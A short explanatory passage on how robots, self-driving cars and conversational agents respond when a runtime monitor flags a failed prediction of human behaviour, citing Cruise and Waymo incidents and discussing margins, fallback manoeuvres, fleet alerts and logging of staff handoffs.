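### What to do when the alarm goes off

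An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second approach each other head-on. If the monitor takes a second to detect that the prediction is wrong and the robot takes another half second to stop, the two get 3.35 metres closer before the robot stops. If they are closer than that when the pedestrian departs from the prediction, the alarm comes too late. A safety margin requires no detection time, so a robot needs one even if its monitor is excellent.

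The response to an alarm should not depend on the prediction that has just failed. A robot on a sidewalk can nearly always slow down and leave more room. A car halfway through a left turn has no such easy option, as the 2022 Cruise crash showed, and stopping may be the worst choice. Its planner should commit to a manoeuvre only while the car has a way out that works even if the other driver does not cooperate. An onboard check of the planned path can enforce this, as long as the check does not use the same predictor.

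After a single prediction error, the robot usually only needs to replan. If the same kind of error recurs, it should keep a wider margin or be banned from the manoeuvre until engineers have recalibrated the predictor. Cruise imposed such a ban when it temporarily stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns. In a fleet that shares one predictor, one vehicle's alarm should also reach the others. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup several minutes apart, which might have been enough time to warn the second car.

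A conversational agent usually has more time and safer options than a robot among pedestrians. It can ask the person what they want instead of predicting it, withdraw an aggressive offer, or pass the conversation to a member of staff. Developers should label conversations passed to staff separately in the log, because people may speak differently to a human. If those replies went into the calibration data, the agent's next margin would reflect how people talk to staff rather than to the agent.
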